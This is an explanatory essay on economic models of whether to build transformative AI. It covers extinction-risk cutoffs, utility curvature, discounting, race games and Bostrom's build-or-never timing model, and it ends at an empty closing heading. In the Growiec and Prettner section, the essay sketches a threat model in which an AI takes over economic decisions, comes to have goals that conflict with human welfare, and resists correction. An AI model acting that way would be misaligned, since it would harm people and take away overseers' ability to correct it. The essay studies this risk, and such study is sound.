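# Should transformative AI be built at all? Economic models of extinction risk, discounting and races

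## The question and the tools used to answer it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence able to do most economically valuable work, and so to change economic growth at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Many researchers expect it to make people much richer and cure the diseases that now kill them. Many also warn that it could escape human control and kill everyone. Economists and philosophers have built formal models to weigh these benefits against the risk of extinction and assess whether a society should build the technology now, later, or never.

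A society that builds transformative AI now gets the gains soonest but faces the danger at its present size. If it waits, safety research may shrink the danger, but people alive today go without the gains in the meantime, and some die before cures arrive. A society that never builds it gives up the gains for good. The danger is existential risk, the probability of human extinction or of an equally complete and permanent loss. Most of the models treat it as the death of everyone.

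In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for "pacing", which means slowing AI development, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. The Times of Israel reported in *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* (2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly said they agreed.

### Weighing a gamble with everyone's life

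Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the people in it. Expected utility is the average of that number over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose that humanity's future has a utility of 100 without transformative AI, 125 with AI that goes well, and 0 if everyone dies. If building the AI carries a 10% chance of extinction, its expected utility is 0.9 × 125 = 112.5, which is better than not building it. At a 30% chance, its expected utility falls to 87.5, which is worse. The two options tie at 1 − 100/125 = 20%. This is the risk cutoff, the probability of extinction below which building has the higher expected utility. The social planner is an imagined person who does this calculation on everyone's behalf and can carry out the result.

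One objection to this method is that there is no record of past extinctions from which to estimate the probability. Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister and economist, concedes in his Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026) that this makes expected values harder to apply, but he thinks that giving up on them would leave no disciplined way to reckon with the loss. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei objects to treating AI development as a throw of dice with fixed odds, because the odds depend on how developers build the systems and how societies govern them. The simplest models do use fixed odds, but others let the risk fall with waiting or with spending on safety.

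How high the good outcome scores depends largely on how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The same sum of money does far more for a poor person than for a rich one, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones points out in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. The usual formula for the utility of a year lived at consumption c is

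u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ),

which becomes ū + log c when γ = 1. The parameter γ is the curvature of utility. Set today's consumption at 1. With γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same 0.69 units of utility, without end. With γ = 2, the first doubling adds 0.5, the next 0.25 and the one after that 0.125, and all the doublings there could ever be add up to 1. Whenever γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, ū, that no amount of consumption can pass.

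The constant ū doesn't affect most economic choices, since it adds the same amount to every option. It matters here because one option is death, which the models assign a utility of zero. With γ above 1, the consumption term is negative, so without a large enough positive constant, life would have lower utility than death. To estimate ū, economists use what people pay to avoid small risks of dying. If someone will pay $10,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of death, the implied "value of a statistical life" is a thousand times that, or $10 million.

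Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, turns that figure into the value of a year of life. A 40-year-old American with 40 years left and a statistical life worth $10 million has years worth about $250,000 each. Consumption per person is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. In symbols,

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c) ≈ 6,

where u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar. Dividing by u′(c) converts utility into dollars, and dividing by c converts dollars into years of consumption. The answer can exceed 1 because the conversion uses the last dollar a person spends, which brings the least satisfaction, whereas losing the whole year also means losing the first dollars, the ones that bought food and shelter.

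With v = 6 and γ = 2, a year at today's American standard of living has a utility of 6, and the ceiling ū is 7. Infinite wealth would then add one sixth to the value of a year of life. If γ is 1, there is no ceiling, and enough wealth could double or triple that value. The $250,000 figure fits both values of γ equally well, so it can't be used to choose between them.

### Risk and welfare over time

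A hazard rate describes a danger that lasts for years. It is the probability per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate is a constant δ per year, the chance of surviving T years is e^(−δT). For one person, a constant death rate of 1% a year means a life expectancy of 100 years. For humanity, Leigh's lecture cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from all causes at 1 in 6 over the coming century. Spread evenly over the hundred years, that is a hazard rate of about 0.18% a year. If that rate persisted for ten centuries, the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe throughout would be about 16%.

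That calculation assumes state risk, which builds up for as long as the world stays at a given level of technology. Transition risk comes from moving to a new level, as when developers switch on a new kind of system that either kills everyone or turns out to be safe. Models differ in which kind of risk they include, and this directly affects what delay does. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a race model in which the danger persists for as long as AI capabilities exceed what safety research can handle, even while every developer pauses. Delay doesn't change a pure transition risk unless someone uses the time to reduce it.

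Discounting gives less weight to things that come later. Pure time preference, ρ, is the rate at which welfare counts for less merely because it comes later, so welfare t years from now gets the weight e^(−ρt). Economists commonly discount future income at 3 to 5% a year. Leigh points out that if lives are discounted at 5%, one life today outweighs 8 billion lives five hundred years from now. Compounding at that rate in fact gives about 39 billion lives. At 1% a year it gives about 145, so a change of four percentage points alters the answer by a factor of more than a hundred million.

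Most of the welfare models adjust ρ for births and deaths. If the planner adds up the welfare of everyone alive at each date, births at rate b raise the future population and deaths at rate m lower it, so welfare per person is discounted at an effective rate of ρ − b + m. Jones's starting values give a rate of 2%, at which a constant level of welfare that lasts forever is worth 50 years of that welfare. At 0.1%, it is worth 1,000 years. Extinction destroys this whole sum, so the results of these models depend heavily on the discount rate.

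Whether to count births is a moral choice. On a person-affecting view, only people who exist now count, so extinction is terrible because it kills them, but nobody is wronged by never having been born. On an impersonal view, everyone who might exist later counts too. Leigh takes the distinction from the philosopher Derek Parfit and leans towards the second view, while granting that it has difficulties too. Someone who holds the first view leaves b out of the formula and discounts at ρ + m, because people alive today die at rate m and people born later are not added to the sum.

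Put together, these tools give the quantity that a planner tries to make as large as possible:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) S(t) u(c_t) dt,

where S(t) is the chance that humanity is still alive at time t and the integral adds up all future dates. AI that goes well raises u(c_t). The danger lowers S(t), and once extinction has happened no later growth can repair the loss.

### The planner's question and the single party's question

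Unlike a planner, who controls what everyone does, a real company or government controls only itself, and what it achieves by holding back depends on what its rivals do. Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies such choices. Suppose two AI developers, A and B, can each hold back or race. Each cell of the table gives A's payoff first and B's second, and the numbers are only for illustration.

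| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore A's dominant strategy, the choice that is best whatever the other side does, and B's too, because the payoffs are symmetric. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. The only one in this game, which has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, is for both to race. Each side then gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

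A developer that wins by rushing is also exposed to the disaster it may cause, which is a reason to lower both 4s to 2s. With that change, A still does best to race if B races, but it now does best to hold back if B holds back. Neither side has a dominant strategy any longer, and there are two Nash equilibria, one where both race and one where both hold back. This is a coordination game, or trust dilemma. Much of the dispute over AI races is about whether the payoff for racing while the other side holds back is closer to 4 or to 2.

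The planner can pick any cell of the table, and would pick the top left one in either game, but A can pick only a row. So "should humanity build this?" and "should we stop, given that they may not?" can have different answers even when everybody agrees on the size of the danger. Suppose that two developers together create a 10% chance of extinction and that either one alone would create 8%. A planner who stops both removes ten percentage points of risk, while a developer who stops by itself removes only two and gives up all its profits.

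The race argument concerns the second question. It says, roughly, that we should go on building the technology because rivals will build it whatever we do. Stopping would not remove the danger, and we would lose the profits and our say in how the technology turns out. Fudenberg and Koh name the investor Marc Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen among those who have put forward versions of this argument. It can fail if the rival's choice depends on ours, or if having one fewer racer makes the race much safer. Even if it succeeds, it shows only that stopping alone is futile. It gives no reason to think that the world is better off with the technology than without it.

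People often treat the two questions as one. Amodei writes that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The first half of that sentence answers the planner's question, and the second half answers the single party's. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, separates the questions more clearly. Its signatories think society may need the option to buy time, and say that each company and country is under strong competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

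*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows how far the answers can diverge. In its model, once the market is large enough, firms race towards human-level AI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. Leigh gives a more general reason to expect too little caution. Whoever pays for safety bears the whole cost, but the benefit also goes to other countries and, if their welfare counts, to people not yet born.

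The second question also involves the discount rate. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms maximise future profits, discounted at a rate r and multiplied by the chance that no disaster has yet happened. This is the planner's formula with profit in place of utility. A firm that discounts heavily gives little weight to the profits that a later disaster would wipe out.

### Where the models came from

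The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the trade-off between delay and risk in 2003. He argued that every delay in reaching an advanced civilisation loses an enormous number of possible lives, but that even a small cut in extinction risk is worth a long delay.

The economic side began with health care. Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, asked why health had grown from 5.2% of American spending in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000. They argued that extra consumption within a year has diminishing returns, while an extra year of life brings a whole new year of utility. A third car adds little for someone who already has two, so as people get richer, they rationally spend a larger share of their money on staying alive. In *Life and Growth* (2016), Jones applied the idea to technology in general and found that a rich society may do best to slow its growth or steer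 invention towards saving lives. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a young economist, summed up that paper in *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* with the phrase "safety is a luxury good".

Aschenbrenner's *Existential risk and growth* (2020) applied the idea to the survival of the species. Jones had modelled individual deaths, but Aschenbrenner used a single hazard rate for all of humanity. He suggested that the world may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it. Jones turned to AI in a 2023 working paper, which *American Economic Review: Insights* published as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). He observed that an AI able to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to be able to end human life, and asked how much risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for higher living standards.

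## How much extinction risk faster growth can justify

Jones answers his question in *The AI Dilemma* with two small models. In one, a planner decides how long to run a dangerous AI before switching it off. In the other, the planner decides whether to switch it on at all, knowing that it may kill everyone at once. If faster growth in consumption is the only benefit, the acceptable one-off risk runs from about 2% to more than 90%, and most of that range comes from the curvature of utility. (If AI also lengthens lives, the acceptable risk can be much higher.)

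### How long to run a dangerous AI

Suppose that AI raises consumption per person at a rate g for as long as it runs, and that while it runs it carries an extinction hazard of δ. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and humanity is still alive with probability e^(−δT). Jones simplifies by letting all of this happen at once. The planner picks T, humanity immediately survives or dies, and the survivors consume the same amount for ever after. With N people and pure time preference ρ, expected welfare is

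e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

One more year of AI costs δ × u(c) per person, because it adds a probability δ of losing everything. It brings g × c × u′(c), because consumption rises by g × c and each extra unit adds u′(c) to utility. The planner goes on while the gain exceeds the cost and stops when the two are equal. Dividing both by c × u′(c) turns this into a short rule:

v(c) = g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, and the right side is the growth gained per unit of risk. N and ρ multiply the gain and the loss equally, so they cancel. The discount rate therefore has no effect in this model, but only because Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk occur at a single moment. The planner eventually stops because v(c) rises with consumption, which means people lose more by dying as they get richer.

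Jones assumes growth of g = 10% a year with AI and an extinction risk of δ = 1% a year. American incomes have grown by about 2% a year for the past 150 years. Under these assumptions, the planner should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, up from six today. With log utility (γ = 1) and today's consumption set to 1, v(c) = 6 + log c, so log c has to reach 4. Consumption must therefore rise 55-fold, which takes 40 years at 10% growth. American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. The chance of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the planner accepts a 1-in-3 chance of human extinction.

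This gamble raises expected utility per year only from 6 to 0.67 × 10 = 6.7. If the planner stopped after 20 years, consumption would be about seven times today's, the extinction risk would be 18%, and expected utility would be 6.55. The second 20 years add 15 percentage points of extinction risk and raise expected utility by only about 2%. A planner with even slight doubts about the inputs would have good reason to stop well before 40 years.

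With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c and the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is 1.57 times today's level. Consumption takes 4.5 years of AI to grow that much, at a total risk of 4%. With γ = 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years and accepts a risk of about 2%.

If the hazard is 2% a year instead of 1%, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner shuts the AI down immediately, whatever γ is. The same is true for any hazard above 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year. The table applies the same rule to hazards of 0.5% and 1.5%.

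| Hazard per year | Log utility: years of use | Log utility: total risk | γ = 2: years of use | γ = 2: total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% | 11 | 5% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 1.5% | 7 | 10% | 0.9 | 1% |
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Jones says that his two hazards are "completely made up", and a range of uncertainty that includes 1% surely also includes 2%. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) questions a more basic assumption in this kind of work, that a superintelligence with goals different from ours would harm humans. If it might not, the right hazard is lower.

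The invented hazard rate matters a great deal with log utility and less with γ = 2. With log utility, a safer AI leads the planner to accept a larger total risk, because the AI is worth running for so much longer. That total approaches 63% as the hazard approaches zero. With γ = 2, the hazard still affects how long the planner runs the AI, but the total risk accepted never exceeds about 5.4%, so the planner should be cautious whatever the hazard and growth rate.

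### If growth continues without AI

In the simple model, growth stops as soon as the AI is off. But incomes were growing before such systems existed and would presumably keep growing without them. Allowing for this weakens the case for AI in two ways. If ordinary growth is 2%, a year of AI adds 8 percentage points of growth rather than 10. Extinction also destroys more, because people's lives would have improved even without AI.

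Suppose that growth and danger now arrive year by year, and write g₀ for ordinary growth. With log utility, the planner's stopping rule becomes

6 + log c + g₀/ρ = (g − g₀)/δ.

The new term on the left, g₀/ρ, is the value of future ordinary growth, which equals 1 at a discount rate of 2%. The right-hand side is now 8, so log c needs to reach only 1, and the planner switches the AI off after 10 years instead of 40. By then, consumption has risen by a factor of 2.7, and the total risk is about 10% instead of 33%.

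With γ = 2, the planner never switches the AI on, because the left-hand side becomes 7c(1 + g₀/ρ) − 1, which is already 13 at today's consumption, well above 8. The AI would be worth using only if the hazard were below about 0.6% a year. Ordinary growth matters less if AI is more productive. At 30% growth and a 1% hazard, the planner with γ = 2 runs the AI for about two and a half years, compared with five if there were no ordinary growth.

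### A single gamble, and the ceiling on utility

Jones's other model includes ordinary growth from the start. The planner chooses once between a world that grows at 2% for ever and a world that grows at 10% for ever. Choosing AI carries a one-off probability of extinction, which takes effect immediately. If U₀ is welfare without AI and U_AI is welfare with AI that goes well, the risk cutoff is

p* = 1 − U₀/U_AI.

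For γ = 2 and an effective discount rate of 2%, welfare per person is

U = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + g).

The first term, 350, is what welfare would be if everyone's utility were at its upper limit from now on. The second is the shortfall caused by limited consumption. At 2% growth the shortfall is 25, so U₀ = 325. At 10% growth it is 8.3, so U_AI = 341.7. The cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

If AI delivers an economic singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite the moment the AI is switched on, the shortfall disappears. But welfare rises only to 350, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/350 = 7.1%, and even infinite wealth does not justify a 1-in-10 chance of extinction. The gain is small because utility today is already 6 out of a possible 7, and ordinary growth would eventually close most of the gap that AI closes immediately.

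| Curvature of utility | Cutoff at 10% growth | Cutoff for an immediate singularity |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 93% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

The top row uses γ = 1.01 because log utility (γ = 1) has no ceiling. At γ = 1.01 the ceiling is 106, compared with utility of 6 today, so a singularity could make life almost eighteen times as good by this measure. At γ = 1 or below, infinite consumption gives infinite utility, so the cutoff is 100% and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this "unappealing" and sees that as consistent with the fact that many economists use values of γ above 1.

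Jones told Stanford GSB Insights that growth of 10% a year "would be just as good as a singularity". In his own model, this is roughly true when γ = 2, where 10% growth brings two thirds of the gain from a singularity. It is far from true when γ is near 1, where the highest extinction risk worth accepting is 35% for 10% growth and 93% for a singularity.

Studies of how people save, work and take risks mostly give values of γ above 1, and 1.5 is a common choice. With Jones's other inputs, γ = 1.5 gives a cutoff of about 10% for fast growth and 17% for a singularity. But these cutoffs depend on how much utility rises between today's income and fifty times as much, and the studies only cover choices among ordinary incomes.

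The formula treats growth as more of the same consumption, but much of the growth of the past two centuries came as new kinds of goods. A medieval king could not have bought antibiotics or a telephone at any price. If AI brought comparable novelties, it might raise the ceiling as well as move people towards it. If it immediately raised ū from 7 to 8, the cutoff at 10% growth would rise from 4.9% to 17%. The low cutoffs for γ = 2 therefore depend on assuming that even the best possible future is not much better than a comfortable life today.

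### Why poorer people would accept more risk

Jones's figure of six years of consumption for a year of life is an average for the United States. With γ = 2, a year of life is worth 7c − 1 years of consumption, where c is a person's consumption as a multiple of the American average. That comes to 2.5 years for someone who consumes half the average and 13 for someone who consumes twice the average. The poorer person therefore has more reason to risk death for extra money.

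In the simple model with 10% growth, the average American would want the AI switched on at any extinction risk below 1.7% a year. The poorer person would accept up to 4% a year, and the richer person about 0.8%. At a risk of 1% a year, all three would want the AI switched off once their consumption reached 1.57 times the American average, or about $63,000 a year. The poorer person would need more than eleven years of AI to reach that level and would accept an 11% chance of extinction along the way. The richer person already consumes more than that, so would want the AI switched off immediately.

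With log utility, the disagreement almost disappears. The value of a year of life is 5.3 for the person at half the average and 6.7 for the person at twice the average, so the highest hazards they would accept are 1.9% and 1.5%. All of this assumes that AI raises everyone's consumption at the same rate. If the gains went mainly to the owners of AI companies, poorer people would face the same risk for a much smaller gain.

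The formula also gives implausible results at low incomes. With γ = 2, utility falls to zero at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, and is negative below that. Taken literally, this means billions of people alive today would be better off dead. Even at $10,000 a year, the formula values a year of life at less than a year's consumption, which makes little sense, since a person has to be alive to consume anything. Jones chose ū to fit what Americans pay for safety, and the curve does not apply to people who live on a small fraction of an American income. The direction of his result is plausible for moderately poor people, but the model cannot be used to estimate how much risk the poorest would accept.

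### A planner who refuses almost any risk

Two economists have reached a much more cautious answer with the same family of utility functions. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, begin with four uncertain steps: that transformative AI arrives (probability p₁), that it takes over the main decisions in the economy (p₂), that its goals then conflict with human welfare (p₃), and, if they do not conflict at first, that they come to do so later and the AI resists correction (p₄). The probability of doom is

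p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If every step has a probability of one half, this comes to 19%. The second term allows for disasters that arrive long after the takeover, whereas Jones's one-off gamble allows only for immediate ones. An AI might pursue a measure of consumption that leaves out breathable air, and do no harm until it finds a way to produce everything else without breathable air. It might let the side effects of very fast growth pile up. It might also stop working after people have come to depend on machines they can no longer repair.

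In this account, growth explodes only after a takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back, so the benefit comes with the danger. Growiec and Prettner compare ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with growth of 5% to 40% after a takeover, for several discount rates and curvatures of 0.7, 1, 1.5 and 2. In their main case, growth is 30%, the discount rate is 3% and the curvature is 1.5.

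| How extinction might come | The planner builds the AI only if |
|---|---|
| With certainty, at a known date | the date is at least 196 years after the takeover |
| By a one-off chance at the takeover | the chance is below 0.28% |
| By a 0.003% chance at the takeover and a further chance 50 years later | the later chance is below about 1.2% |
| By a hazard that keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption | never |

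Discounting explains why the same planner would accept certain extinction in 196 years but not a 0.3% chance of it now. At a discount rate of 3% a year, welfare after year 196 makes up about 0.28% of the discounted total, so losing all of it for certain is as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything today. Extinction 50 years from now would destroy only about 22% of discounted welfare, so the planner can accept a 1.2% chance of it, four or five times the chance acceptable today.

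Growiec and Prettner conclude that, with realistic risk aversion, a planner would probably avoid developing transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it was "almost" completely safe. With log utility, however, their planner would accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 45%. With a utility curvature of 0.7 and the same growth and discount rates, the planner would build the AI at any risk short of certain extinction.

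The gap between 0.28% and Jones's figures comes mainly from the value of life, and is too wide for curvature to explain. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and set utility at that minimum to zero. Their results follow only if people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum. If consumption is about $40,000 a year, this implies that a person needs less than a dollar a year to stay alive and have a life worth living. With a curvature of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. That is about $17 million for a year of life and nearly $700 million for a statistical life. The figure based on what Americans pay to avoid risk is about $10 million for a statistical life.

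Using Jones's value of 6 in the same model, with everything else unchanged, raises the one-off cutoff from 0.28% to about 16%. The earliest acceptable date for certain extinction moves from 196 to 63 years after the takeover. At a curvature of 2, the one-off cutoff becomes 8%, compared with Growiec and Prettner's figure of about 0.001%. A planner with these preferences is still careful but does not require near-certain safety.

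The welfare comparison also makes an AI takeover look better than it should, because it compares the takeover with ordinary growth of 1.75%. In the paper's scheme, a society that has transformative AI and keeps humans in charge would grow faster than today, with no risk of extinction from AI. If this safer path offered 5% growth, the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk would drop from 16% to about 10%, because a planner who can get much of the benefit safely has less reason to risk extinction for the rest.

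Whether such cutoffs would stop the technology depends on which estimate of the danger is right. Growiec and Prettner report that users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%. Ord puts it at about 10%, while Altman, Amodei and Musk have mentioned figures of about 10 to 25%. With Jones's 4.9% cutoff, for γ = 2 and 10% growth, the planner would go ahead on the Metaculus estimate but not on the others. With a cutoff of 16%, the planner would also go ahead on Ord's estimate and on the lower figures from the company heads, but not on the higher ones. These estimates cover many decades, and some include the chance that no one builds such an AI, so the risk from actually building it would be somewhat higher.

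### Extinction compared with many separate deaths

All these cutoffs are calculated with the utility of death set to zero, which is harmless for one person's choices. But the models also use zero for the death of everyone, so extinction is exactly as bad as the loss of all the lives added together. Jones notes in his closing remarks that his planner therefore treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everybody dies, since each person faces the same 10% risk either way.

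Many people feel that the second is far worse. One reason is that the survivors of a disaster can have children and rebuild, which is impossible after extinction. Jones's model leaves this out because births are a fixed proportion of the population, so a world that loses a tenth of its people always stays a tenth smaller than it would have been. Growiec and Prettner offer a similar evolutionary explanation. A lineage can survive the deaths of many of its members as long as others reproduce, so natural selection should favour more fear of a danger that strikes everyone at once.

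It is easy to see what happens to the cutoff if extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths. Let K be the additional loss, from the end of culture, say, or of everything that earlier generations worked for. The cutoff becomes

p* = (U_AI − U₀)/(U_AI + K).

In the example with γ = 2 and 10% growth, U₀ is 325 and U_AI is 341.7. If K is also 325, so that extinction is as far below zero as the present outlook is above it, the cutoff falls from 4.9% to 2.5%. We cannot infer K from what people spend on seat belts or smoke alarms, because those purchases protect individuals in a world that carries on without them.

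Growiec and Prettner instead suggest that any extra weight people put on extinction would add to the discount rate, and they try several rates. A higher discount rate is a poor substitute for that extra weight, because it gives less weight to the future that extinction would destroy, whereas someone who thinks extinction especially bad wants to protect that future more. They do acknowledge a related weakness in their formula, where one parameter governs both how people spread consumption over time and how humanity feels about risking extinction. They see no obvious reason why the two should match, and ask readers to treat the results with caution.

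In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) changed how the planner values population size. In Jones's formula, twice as many people means twice as much welfare, without limit. harsimony noticed that if AI could speed up population growth enough, the planner would accept almost certain extinction for the chance of a vastly larger population. Doubling population growth from 1% to 2% a year raised the accepted risk from 30%, the figure for Jones's version with longer lives, to 52%. Using the logarithm of population instead lowered the accepted risk to 36%, and a more sharply curved function lowered it to 8%.

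These changes affect the value of additional people. They leave the value of extinction at zero, so extinction is no worse than in Jones's model, and if AI has no effect on population, they barely change the cutoff. The logarithmic version is also flawed because its cutoff depends on whether people are counted singly or in billions. harsimony sets the starting population to 1 for convenience, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so people alive today contribute nothing to welfare and all of it comes from population growth. The 8% figure avoids this problem because it holds with today's actual population, but in that case the rate of population growth barely affects the cutoff.

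## How longer lives raise the acceptable risk

The cutoffs of 4.9% for γ = 2 and 1.9% for γ = 3 are for an AI that makes people richer but no healthier. An AI able to raise growth to 10% a year would probably also speed up medical progress. When Jones adds that benefit to his one-off gamble, the acceptable risk rises several-fold. He assumes that if AI goes well, it halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

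| Curvature of utility | 10% growth, mortality unchanged | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Lower mortality raises the acceptable extinction risk because the two are "in the same units". A person loses their life whether they die of cancer or along with everyone else. With an ordinary death rate m and an extinction hazard δ, the chance of being alive after T years is e^(−(δ+m)T), which depends only on the sum of the two rates. Suppose that AI cuts ordinary mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year but adds an extinction hazard of 0.3%. Each person's risk of dying falls from 1% to 0.8% a year, so the AI is worth having even if it makes nobody richer. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) builds on the same symmetry. In its model, ordinary mortality and extinction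 risk both lead people to discount the future in the same mathematical form.

Longer lives also escape the ceiling on utility, because they add whole years instead of improving existing ones. For γ = 2, halving mortality lowers the effective discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, so welfare with AI becomes

U_AI = 7/0.015 − 1/(0.015 + 0.10) = 458.

Welfare without AI is still 325, and the cutoff is 1 − 325/458, or 29.0%. Almost all of the increase comes from longer lives. If AI halved mortality and left growth at 2%, the cutoff would be 26%. Higher values of γ shrink the benefit of growth, but the cutoff never falls below 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%. If AI cut mortality by only a tenth, the cutoff at 10% growth would be 9.7%, about double the figure for growth alone.

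In Jones's version, part of this gain comes from a larger population, because fewer deaths mean more people later. But the cutoffs are the same for a planner who counts only people alive today and discounts their welfare at 1% a year. If that planner didn't discount and ignored growth, only death rates would matter, and halving them would justify an extinction risk of up to 50%.

### Bostrom's build-or-never model

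Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes this kind of calculation for everyone now alive. The choice is between launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) immediately and never launching it. A failed launch kills everyone at once. Without superintelligence, people have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth, 73, minus the median age of a little over 30. With it, he assumes, medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, life expectancy is 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. Launching at an extinction risk of p raises life expectancy if

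(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

so the cutoff is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

If AI added only 20 years, so that people had 60 years left instead of 40, the cutoff would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If each year after the launch were also twice as good as a year now, the cutoff would rise to 67%. In all these figures, distant years count as much as next year, and discounting them lowers the 97% considerably.

Bostrom compares AI development to surgery, rather than to Russian roulette as some writers have. A patient with advanced heart disease may die on the operating table, but without the operation a small daily risk of death adds up until they die anyway. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century, so he doesn't regard a world without superintelligence as safe.

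The surgery analogy works for one person's prospects but less well for humanity, which isn't dying, because new people replace those who die. A patient's death in surgery also leaves other people alive, which extinction would not. The comparison carries over only if the interests of existing people are all that matter, a person-affecting premise that Bostrom states at the outset. He leaves the impersonal view for later work and writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

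### A bargain that kills 97% of people

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of doom could be read more generally as the expected fraction of the population that a launch kills. On that reading, the calculation also favours a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people, provided the other 3% live for 1,400 years, because the average is then 42 years, against 40 without the launch. Most people would call this an atrocity. For anyone who cares even slightly about later generations, a 97% chance that everybody dies is worse, because it would probably leave nobody to rebuild, so someone who rejects the certain killing seems to have even more reason to reject that risk.

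One reply is that the simple model measures only life expectancy, so it can't show that a 97% risk is acceptable. That is fair, but it also means nobody should quote the 97% as a recommendation. Another reply is that killing people chosen by lottery is morally different from letting a technology go ahead, even when the expected deaths are equal. The lottery also gives a few people very long lives and kills the rest, whereas a shared gamble treats everyone alike. The claimed moral difference is weak, because launching a superintelligence is also a deliberate act, and the people it might kill have not agreed to it. The point about equality is better, although a failed launch would treat everyone alike only in the sense that everyone would die.

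### The person-affecting view and its critics

Arrhenius (2009), in *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?*, gives the slogan behind the person-affecting view, that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Some theorists hope that this avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, Parfit's name for the result that, if welfare is simply added up, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller population of very happy people. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, defends a version of the view by asking whether any particular person would object to an act. A drowning stranger would object if you failed to rescue them, but if you fail to create a happy person, nobody exists who could object.

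*Against person affecting views* (2009) tests the idea that only the welfare of existing people counts by imagining a world in which everyone has been sterilised. People are unhappy about it, but life goes on and no new generation follows. On this view, the end of humanity is bad only to the extent that it upsets them. Likewise, in Bostrom's model, an AI launch that gave everyone 1,400 good years but left them all sterile would score as well as one after which humanity continued.

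Philosophers have long considered a different objection, the non-identity problem, the most serious. Suppose someone can create either a person with a barely good life or a different person with a wonderful one. Neither choice makes anyone worse off, so a simple person-affecting view permits the worse one. Thornley's *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* notes that a growing number of philosophers now accept this verdict and that others have built versions of the view that avoid it, then builds a further dilemma on the same problem.

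A commenter in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* applied its reasoning to earlier generations. Suppose a generation with 40 years left could take a gamble with a 1-in-20 chance of 1,400-year lives and extinction otherwise. Gambling would raise its life expectancy to 70 years, so by that reasoning it should accept. If several generations had taken such gambles, humanity would almost certainly have died out long ago. A defender can answer that this would have wronged nobody, since the people born afterwards would never have existed. The answer is consistent, but many people will see it as a reason to reject the premise.

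Bostrom doesn't claim that the person-affecting view is correct. He described it as a possible part of a more plausible, complex view, and thought it worth working out what that part implies.

### Children, humanity's survival and consent

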